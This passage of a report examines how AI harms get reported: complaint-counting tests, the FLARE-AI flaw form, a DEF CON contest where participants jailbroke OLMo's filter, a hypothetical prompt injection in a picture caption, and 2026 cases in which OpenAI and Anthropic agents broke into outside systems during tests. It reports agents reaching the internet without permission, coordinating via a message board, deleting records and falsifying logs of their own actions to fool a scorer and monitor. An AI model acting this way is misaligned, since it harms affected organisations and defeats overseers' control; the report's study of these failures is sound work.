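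When complaints were less relevant, the betting test raised the alarm sooner, but the groups it flagged were somewhat less badly affected. Members of those groups were still at least 65% more likely than average to suffer the harm, so the test worked well despite irrelevant complaints. The looser counting test was less reliable. When applicants with poor finances complained most and b was 1.6, it needed only 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average true risk of just 1.05. The betting test needed 1,688 reports and flagged groups with an average risk of 1.71.

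However, the chance of complaining did not depend directly on an applicant's race, sex or age in any of the three scenarios. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when two groups suffer the same harm and one complains more readily.

### When one group complains more readily

The test measures who reports, and it reveals who suffers harm only if the two are closely related. If people report only real harm, then

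r / m = relative risk × relative reporting rate

where both terms on the right compare the group with the average user. A high share of reports can come from either. The invented figures below describe a system with 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 belong to the group.

| | Harmed in the group | Harmed elsewhere | Share of harmed people who report (group / others) | Reports (group / others) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
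| Real disparity, equal reporting | 300 | 900 | 10% / 10% | 30 / 90 | 25% |
| No disparity, group reports more | 100 | 900 | 30% / 10% | 30 / 90 | 25% |
| Real disparity, group reports less | 300 | 900 | 10% / 30% | 30 / 270 | 10% |

The first two rows produce the same 120 reports, so with b at 1.5, an administrator watching only this group would get an alarm after about 90 reports in either case. But in the second row, the system harms everyone at the same rate. In the last row, the system harms the group three times as often as other people, but the group files exactly its share of reports, so the gambler slowly loses her money.

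Dai and colleagues allow for some groups reporting harm more readily than others. They ask the administrator to choose a limit, c, on how much more readily any group reports its harm than the average user does. An alarm then implies a relative risk of at least b / c. In their example, c is 1.25 and b is 1.75, so a group that triggers an alarm suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

This protects against the false signal in the second row. That group reports 30% of its harm and the average is 12%, so c would have to be 2.5, and b would have to be at least 2.5 before an alarm showed any extra risk. But at that setting the limit on r is 25%, and the test misses the real disparity in the first row too. The administrator also has to guess c, because nobody can work out reporting rates from the reports alone.

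Feedback on AI products suggests differences in how often people report can be extreme. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Over 16 months, 470 physicians at a large American hospital system used one such product in 50,123 appointments. Only 55 sent written feedback, and one of them sent 151 of the 467 comments. The most common safety problem was wrong or misspelt medication (72 comments), followed by missing details in sleep medicine (67). The sleep comments appear to come largely from one specialist, so they show that the scribe made these errors but not that it handles sleep medicine worse than other fields.

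A test that counted each of those comments as a new bet would soon raise an alarm about sleep medicine, because it would treat 151 comments from one person as if they were separate draws. The administrator could count each person only once, but with a few dozen reporters, the test would then have little data. This would also not stop an organised campaign, since 13 of the first 42 reports were enough for an alarm in the worked example, and 13 people can easily agree to complain.

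In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues accept that reports may be too biased to use, that people may try to manipulate the system, and that many harmed people will never report. They argue for designing around these problems rather than giving up on reporting. For instance, an administrator could verify a sample of reports or use statistical methods to estimate how often different groups report. They also argue that nobody will know how people behave with an AI reporting system until someone builds one.

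Treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate works well against over-reporting, because a developer who checks its logs can find that the system treats the group no worse than anyone else. It works less well against silence, because a harmed group that does not report raises no alarm. The physicians who sent nothing may have corrected the scribe's errors themselves. To find out, the hospital could compare the scribe's drafts with the final notes for a random sample of appointments.

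### Choosing what to count

The betting test needs someone to choose the harm and the groups beforehand, and sycophancy would have been hard to choose before anyone had noticed it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns in 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, without starting from a list of harms. Software grouped the posts by theme, and the researchers tracked how common each theme was. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers' monitoring method could have detected the increase by October, about five months before the puzzling emails reached Sam Altman.

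They developed the method already knowing the outcome, and a growing number of posts about attachment does not show that people were being harmed. But the increase would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate and a topic for a more specific test.

The groups in such a test need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and an AI developer could compare model versions or product settings. Suppose that 40% of an assistant's users have its memory feature switched on, and that they account for 80% of reports like the sister's, about an assistant that feeds a delusion. With b at 1.5, the limit on r is 60%. The best bet is λ = 0.83, and the growth rate is

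0.8 × ln 1.333 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0915

so the developer would get an alarm after about 33 reports. The sister's letter would count as one of them even though nobody could reproduce what she described, provided that the developer could find out whether her brother had memory switched on.

The developer would still have to choose the right baseline. People who switch memory on may use the assistant more, which gives it more chances to go wrong. If they account for 60% of all conversations, the developer could use that figure for m. The limit would then rise to 90%, and their 80% share of reports would no longer justify an alarm.

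## One form for every kind of AI flaw: FLARE-AI

A developer can compare complaints across model versions or memory settings only if the reports record those details. The many existing reporting forms collect different information, and when two companies' models share a flaw, a report may reach only one company. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), which researchers released in July 2026, is meant to solve both problems with one public form for any flaw in any general-purpose AI system.

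### The 2025 proposal

FLARE-AI grew out of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by 34 authors with ties to 24 organisations. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, researchers would describe flaws in a standard report listing the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it breaks. Developers would set up reporting programmes for safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, such as companies that host the model or build products on it. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay.

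Cattell and colleagues had proposed something similar for machine learning models in 2024, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They adapted it from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the security practice of telling the vendor about a weakness and giving it enough time to respond before telling the public.

The 2025 paper also proposes legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Measuring a rare failure may mean asking a chatbot the same dangerous question 600 times, probably with a script. This can look like misuse to the company, whose terms of service may forbid "automatic data collection" or "reverse engineering". Under the proposed safe harbour, a company would publish rules for researchers and promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that someone had broken them. The rules would require researchers to protect privacy, avoid harming users and report responsibly.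 According to Stanford HAI, the proposal also aims to protect researchers from punitive account bans, which can end a study without any lawsuit.

A company's promise binds only that company, so researchers could still face a criminal investigation or claims under copyright law. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that their company has supported a copyright exemption for good-faith AI research. HackerOne has also urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for security research to AI research. The company would benefit commercially from more outside testing because it runs bounty programmes, but the legal risk to researchers is still real.

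A harder problem is that someone collecting dangerous answers can claim to be a researcher. A company cannot tell the difference from prompts alone, so it may hesitate to exempt unknown people from its automatic bans.

### A trial at a hacking conference

Several people behind these proposals had already tested flaw reporting in public. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a two-day contest held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

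Participants had to show that OLMo did not match its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers deliberately made the card too ambitious, for example by claiming that the model supported all common uses of a language model. Judges considered whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. The card thus supplied the "expected result" that reports about AI usually lack.

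The judges sent most reports back at the first check, most often because they showed only one example of a known kind of failure. Most participants had tried to get harmful requests past WildGuard, OLMo's safety filter. Suppose that a model card claims a filter stops 95% of such requests. Someone who tries 40 of them will probably get at least one through even if the claim is true:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

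One success does not contradict the card. If eight of the 40 requests get through, the report is much stronger, because a filter that works as claimed would let through eight or more only about 0.07% of the time. This assumes that the 40 requests are a fair sample of those the claim covers. The contest platform recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not show the judges only the failures.

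One participant, a security engineer, kept submitting single jailbreaks and grew frustrated when the judges rejected them. During the first day the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. That evening they excluded jailbreaks from the $50 award because participants could mass-produce them. The engineer then learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments.

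Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The judges agreed that this was a flaw and changed the model card to exclude legal advice. They expected the change to make harm much less likely among responsible users but did not measure this. The contest version of OLMo could still give the same advice to anyone who had not read the card. When judges compare a model only with its own documentation, a developer can resolve a report by narrowing the documentation without changing the model.

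Judging some reports also required knowledge of law or chemistry, and whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it or on local customs. The judges also discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse instead of issuing the refusal itself, so OLMo could still answer. Participants could not see this, and many of their reports partly reflected the faulty connection.

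The contest's judges came from OLMo's developer and its safety partner, although Longpre and colleagues describe them as independent. Volunteers helped participants make their case. The judges and volunteers spent much of the contest explaining in person what a good report looked like. McGregor and colleagues think the contest would have failed without this help, which a web form cannot easily provide.

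### Twelve ways to report a flaw

To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing or proposed reporting systems. Three allow anonymous reports, eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations, and nine offer a way to make them public. The table shows some of the differences. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems.

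| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI content report | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic vulnerability report | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

A longer form does not always collect more useful information. OpenAI's content form has about twice as many fields as its bounty form but covers fewer kinds of information. The survey predates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026.

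Longpre and colleagues identified five problems. Many AI researchers did not know that the forms existed or which one to use. The forms accept different kinds of flaws and use incompatible categories. Most have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details that developers need, such as the version, to an open text field. Recipients seldom pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Few forms include instructions for handling material that may be illegal to possess.

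Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers, and staff of incident databases and bounty platforms. Some security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found. Most of the organisations were in North America and Europe, and ordinary users were not among the groups consulted.

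### Filling in the form

A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers about harm and intent determine the type of report, so the person does not need to know the terminology.

| | Someone could misuse the flaw | No likely misuse |
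|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

These answers also determine which fields she sees. For example, questions about an attacker's methods appear only if misuse is plausible. The six required fields cover the reporter, the system, the time, and the flaw's type, description and impact. Contact details are optional, and someone who does not know the model can choose "unknown". She can also add reproduction steps, failure rates, files and a session identifier.

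The consultation led to several changes. The form now asks about the flaw's impact before the detailed description, to help people decide what to write. It also asks for separate ratings of harm to individuals and to society, because academics pointed out that sycophancy may seem minor for one person but be severe across a whole population. A single rating could easily make such a flaw look unimportant.

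FLARE-AI turns a reporter's answers into a file with a standard label for each piece of information, such as the model or the severity. A recipient's software can then sort the report without anyone retyping it. By default, FLARE-AI does not store the report. The reporter can download it and keep it private, or send it to any of the recipients FLARE-AI suggests.

### A flaw that two developers share

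Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a picture caption on a web page. When browsing agents from two developers read the page, they sometimes type the user's home address into a form the attacker controls. The attack works in 12 of 100 attempts on one agent and 31 of 100 on the other.

In FLARE-AI, the researcher answers that the flaw has not caused harm but someone could misuse it, so her report becomes a vulnerability report. She selects both agents, enters their versions and failure rates, and attaches the page. She also states when she plans to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first. The system suggests sending the report to both developers, CERT/CC and some incident databases. She removes the databases for now because publication could help attackers.

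If the developers' forms were as long as Anthropic's and Google's, separate reports to both developers, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database would require 33 or 34 answers, compared with six in FLARE-AI. But CERT/CC's own form requires 13, so its staff might ask the researcher for more information. She might also have to use the developers' own programmes to get a bounty, since Longpre and colleagues do not describe any payment through FLARE-AI.

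According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerability reports. CERT/CC's experts review a report and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. These might include a travel company that has built its booking assistant on one of the models, a fact the researcher would have no reason to know. CERT/CC can also help coordinate when the flaw is announced. If one developer fixed its agent and announced the flaw immediately, attackers would know what to try on the other developer's agent.

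This process is less suited to sycophancy, even when two models share the flaw. CERT/CC can give a vulnerability a number in the public CVE catalogue, but no attacker is involved when an assistant reinforces a user's delusion. Secrecy also matters less, because an early warning could help families and would be of little use to attackers.

Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for a similar reason. Under the policy, the usual security practice of telling the developer first applies mainly to reproducible weaknesses that attackers could exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. Most problems with model behaviour do not fit that description. The same form can collect both kinds of report, but recipients should not automatically keep both secret for the same length of time.

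### Abuse material involving children

If a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the reporter cannot continue with the ordinary form, which directs them to specialised authorities instead. Child safety experts recommended bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing or submitting evidence of such material may be illegal, whether it is real or AI-generated. If a reporter attached an image, FLARE-AI could also spread it to several organisations.

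These experts also noted that people might describe the problem as harm to children or a violation of human rights, so the warning appears with those categories as well as with sexual content, in case someone gave the wrong answer at the start. In the survey, only the AI Incident Database's form had guidance on such material, although Google directs researchers to a separate page for reporting illegal content.

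The disadvantage is that the developer may not learn about the flaw through FLARE-AI. Some of the child safety experts suggested allowing a second report, without files or free text, that would only name the model and state that it had produced such material. That would give the developer a reason to investigate without spreading the evidence. The published design blocks these reports entirely.

### Short forms and detailed reports

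Security researchers told the team that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting, while developers wanted enough detail to find the conversation, reproduce the flaw and determine which country's laws applied. As a compromise, the form requires only six answers and encourages reporters to add more detail. A report with only those six answers may give the developer nothing to test, and if the reporter also leaves out contact details, nobody can ask for more. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need follow-up information.

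The sister in the earlier example could submit a report about the assistant that agrees with her brother's suspicions. She would name the app, choose "unknown" for the model and select psychological harm. Nobody would reject the report for not being about security. But she could not supply the session identifier, so the developer might not be able to find the conversations.

Her report could add to a count of similar complaints if someone collected them. FLARE-AI does not store reports, so that would be up to the recipients. The AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports, so it is probably not a suitable place for a private family matter.

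Making reports easier to send also gives recipients more to read. If a worthless report goes to five organisations, staff at all five have to dismiss it. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* relays experts' concern about filtering out irrelevant reports. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that many nearly identical reports, with small changes to the prompt, could flood the system. They suggested software that recognises similar reports even when the wording differs.

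After the DEF CON contest, McGregor and colleagues recommended giving priority to people with a record of good reports, which is difficult when reporters are anonymous. FLARE-AI may offer a compromise because it converts the reporter's identity into a code that recipients cannot easily reverse. If the same person always receives the same code, recipients could recognise a reliable reporter without knowing who she is. But this would not help a first-time reporter, such as the sister, who has no record.

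### Adoption and evidence so far

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July, when it was still a demonstration. It delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. To reach other organisations, a reporter could download the file and a list of suggested recipients but had to contact them herself. The connection to VINCE is the clearest sign of adoption, because CERT/CC has staff and an established process for acting on reports. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped design FLARE-AI, but that does not commit them to answering reports within any particular time.

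Other groups are starting to propose their own reporting systems. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, suggested a confidential channel called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Organisations would use it to report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses, which the alliance would analyse. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has worked on both SAFE and FLARE-AI. The two could complement each other because FLARE-AI is open to anyone, but if they use different formats, reporters will have another form to fill in. El Destape also mentions a US bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write rules for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database.

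Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. In sessions with security researchers, the team found confusing terms and missing options and corrected them. The sessions suggest that the form became easier for experts to use, but the participants had already found a flaw and agreed to report it. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research.

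A useful test would record when each affected developer first heard of a shared flaw and when it fixed its own model. Researchers could then compare flaws reported through FLARE-AI with similar ones reported to a single company. They would have to adjust for reporters' experience, since experienced reporters may choose FLARE-AI more often. They would also need the developers to disclose the dates, because FLARE-AI keeps no central record of the reports.

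## Reports from people who do not use the system: the agent intrusions of 2026

FLARE-AI can suggest recipients for a report once the reporter has named the AI system, but an organisation that finds an AI agent on its server often cannot name it. The organisation may never have used the developer's products, and so may have no feedback button, account or session identifier. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems during training and testing. In one case the affected organisation noticed first and did not know whom to contact. In the others the developer found out first, weeks or months after the intrusion, and then had to find someone to tell.

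### Hugging Face: nine days to a name

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the intrusion.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model powered it. It suggests either a jailbroken commercial model or an openly available one without restrictions. The attack actually came from a developer's own internal test, which neither guess covered. With no developer to contact, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public.

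According to OpenAI's technical report, the company learned of the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.) So the two companies were in touch for about three days before either knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

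OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered by coincidence that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own test servers. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these, which its attacker had taken. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

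OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test, but the staff on call said the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal server, OpenAI opened a security incident. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling that incident did not know of the message board or understand its significance. The observation from May had stalled inside the company, as Allan Brooks's complaint about ChatGPT did at customer support.

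METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the scale of the attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope, so METR did not check what OpenAI knew or when.

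OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify affected parties. The attackers had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face also had a complaint that no vulnerability report would cover. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open model on its own computers instead and reported the problem to the providers. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives security teams wider access to its models. This solves the problem for Hugging Face, but a smaller organisation with an intruder on its server may not get the same offer.

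### The Medicare portal: 83 days to an email

On 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and nobody in the Australian government noticed. The agent was researching medical spending for a task OpenAI had set, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

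Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found the intrusion in a review of billions of past agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The whole delay was 83 days, and OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 of them.

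OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. The developer was reporting as an outsider, and its email went through the same steps as a stranger's.

| Time after OpenAI's email | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 36 hours | The agency's security team found the email in a daily check and began triage |
| 4 days | Staff began to check whether the vulnerability was real |
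| 5 days | They confirmed it, rated the impact as low, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
| 7 days | The agency's head of security briefed the minister's advisers |
| 9 days | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it |

The wording of the email probably contributed to this. It reported a "security vulnerability", although it also said that an OpenAI model had read parts of internal files and created a test file on the server. It makes sense to verify a stranger's vulnerability report before alarming a minister, since the report may be wrong, but an organisation that learns of an intrusion has more reason to tell its leaders at once and verify the details afterwards.

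Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He called the response "not good enough" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

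The motive in Kwon's first explanation is reasonable, but the result was bad. Services Australia had server records that OpenAI did not, and could have helped establish the facts from August. Meanwhile, the portal stayed online with a weakness that someone else could have found.

The government was also reluctant to publicise the breach. On 18 September the agency's head of security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about it without the other's consent. An affected organisation may need such a delay to repair its systems, but operators of similar portals learn nothing in the meantime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breaches later that month.

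OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Some evidence suggests that it does. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, because it now monitors training in real time. By the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

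### Anthropic's evaluations: three months, then seven

Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests for intrusions because OpenAI had admitted to one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did.

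Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Once it knew, it gave notice much faster than OpenAI had with Medicare. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third.

In one case an outsider did notice a problem. The security systems of PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but 15 systems had already run it. The account that uploaded it used a disposable email address, so PyPI had little reason to contact Anthropic. Anthropic has since said that it notified all affected parties, but not whether these include the owners of all 15 systems.

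The same follow-up reports a fourth intrusion, in January 2026, at a fourth organisation. The July review had covered 141,006 test runs and missed it. The breach went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, partly because it was collecting records for METR, an outside organisation that had agreed to investigate. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as severe.

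Anthropic's account of the other cases also changed. In July it described the most serious one as the theft of credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows. In the follow-up it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also withdrew its suggestion that Claude had attacked real targets simply because it believed they were simulated, and now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. These corrections show that an early notice will contain mistakes, but that doesn't justify waiting, because an organisation can change its passwords after an incomplete warning and the developer can correct the rest later.

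Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that it had not fully answered his questions about its rules for notifying affected parties and the government. He pointed out that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring, stricter requirements for contractors and a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour.

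### Finding the right address

The table puts the delays side by side. For Anthropic, it separates the three cases of July from the one found in August.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| From intrusion to developer's awareness | 9 days | Up to 54 days | Up to about 3 months | About 7 months |
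| From awareness to notice | Same day | At least 29 days | 3 days | Not published |

Of the four organisations whose experience is public (Hugging Face, Services Australia and the two that Anthropic reached in July), only Hugging Face had detected its intruder. It is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, so a school or a small charity would probably be less likely to notice an intrusion. The table also leaves out any intrusion that both sides missed. A channel for affected outsiders would catch only some of these cases, and developers have to search their own records for the rest.

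Such a channel could still have helped Hugging Face. Its investigators had two useful clues, the name of an OpenAI server and an account on another service where the agents stored files. It is not public when they found these clues or whether they recognised the server's owner. If they had sent both clues to the security teams of five large AI developers on 14 July, in a single report of the kind FLARE-AI can route to several recipients, each developer could have searched its test records for them. OpenAI would have had a chance to find a match six days sooner, even if nobody knew which model was responsible.

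The report would need different information from what a product's feedback form collects. The affected organisation cannot supply a conversation or the model's version, but it can supply times, network addresses, account names and copies of files. It should not send working passwords to five companies. A developer also has to check that the sender controls the affected system, or an impostor could use the channel to learn about weaknesses in someone else's system.

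Someone who correctly guesses which model was involved may still not know who was running it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Claude took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Someone who recognised Claude in that case would have written to Anthropic, which would have had to pass the report to the institute.

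### What counts under California's law

An affected outsider can also write to a government office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It instructs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The reporter does not have to be a user of the system. The Act covers "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

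- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

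A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if the model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

None of the three intrusions is known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so only the clause about deception might apply. The Hugging Face attack might satisfy it. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions, and had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, so the exception for evaluations that elicit deception arguably does not apply. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that subverted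 OpenAI's monitoring or demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

Hugging Face could not have made this argument in July, because the evidence was in OpenAI's files. The Act requires the reporting channel to collect the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Hugging Face could have supplied the date and the description. Outsiders are least able to prove the only part of the definition that does not require injury or large-scale harm.

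The Medicare breach does not seem to qualify, since nothing published suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Anthropic's cases probably don't either, because the company reports no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. However, when Anthropic later ran a monitoring system over the record, one model's reasoning was misleading enough to fool it.

A chatbot-related delusion does not meet the definition even if the person dies. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and a chatbot that agrees with a user's false beliefs is not out of its developer's control in any ordinary sense. So the sister in the earlier example could send California a report, but she could not truthfully explain why the incident qualifies.

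The Act also treats reports from developers and the public differently. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. The office's first anonymised summary is due in 2027, and until then there are no official figures on how many members of the public have used the channel or what became of their reports.

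### What the EU Code asks of developers

In the European Union, a developer's duty to report comes from the AI Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, describes how developers of the most capable models can fulfil it. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

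- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the Code, developers have between two and 15 days to send a first report to the EU's AI Office, depending on the harm. The deadline is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. The period begins when the developer knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

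This definition fits the delusion cases much better than California's does. If the brother went to hospital with a psychosis that the assistant had probably made worse, the developer would have to report it. The word "indirectly" means the assistant need not be the only cause. Even a probable link would still be hard to establish without the conversations.

It is less certain that the AI Act requires reports of the intrusions. Hugging Face suffered a serious breach by any ordinary standard, but an internal prototype did most of the damage, and the Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release. The attack probably still counts because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. There is a fair argument for reporting Anthropic's most serious case, which involved a model it sells, real user data and deleted records. The Medicare breach probably doesn't qualify,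 since Australian officials rated its impact as low and the model was unreleased.

| Case | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable, under the deception clause | Probably |
| Medicare portal | No | Probably not |
| Anthropic's most serious case | Probably not | Arguable |
| Delusion that leads to hospital treatment | No | Yes, if the model probably contributed |

Under the Code, developers should also review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. They should make it easier for users, companies that build on their models and "other third parties" to report serious incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the developer or the authorities. "Other third parties" is wide enough to include the sister and Hugging Face. But the Code does not require developers to reply to them, and a developer can hardly tell affected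 outsiders about its reporting channel before it knows they exist.

Under both sets of rules, the developer reports to a regulator. Neither requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, sometimes do. OpenAI could have met the Code's deadline for reporting a breach like Medicare's without Services Australia finding out until September.

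### Should the thresholds be lower?

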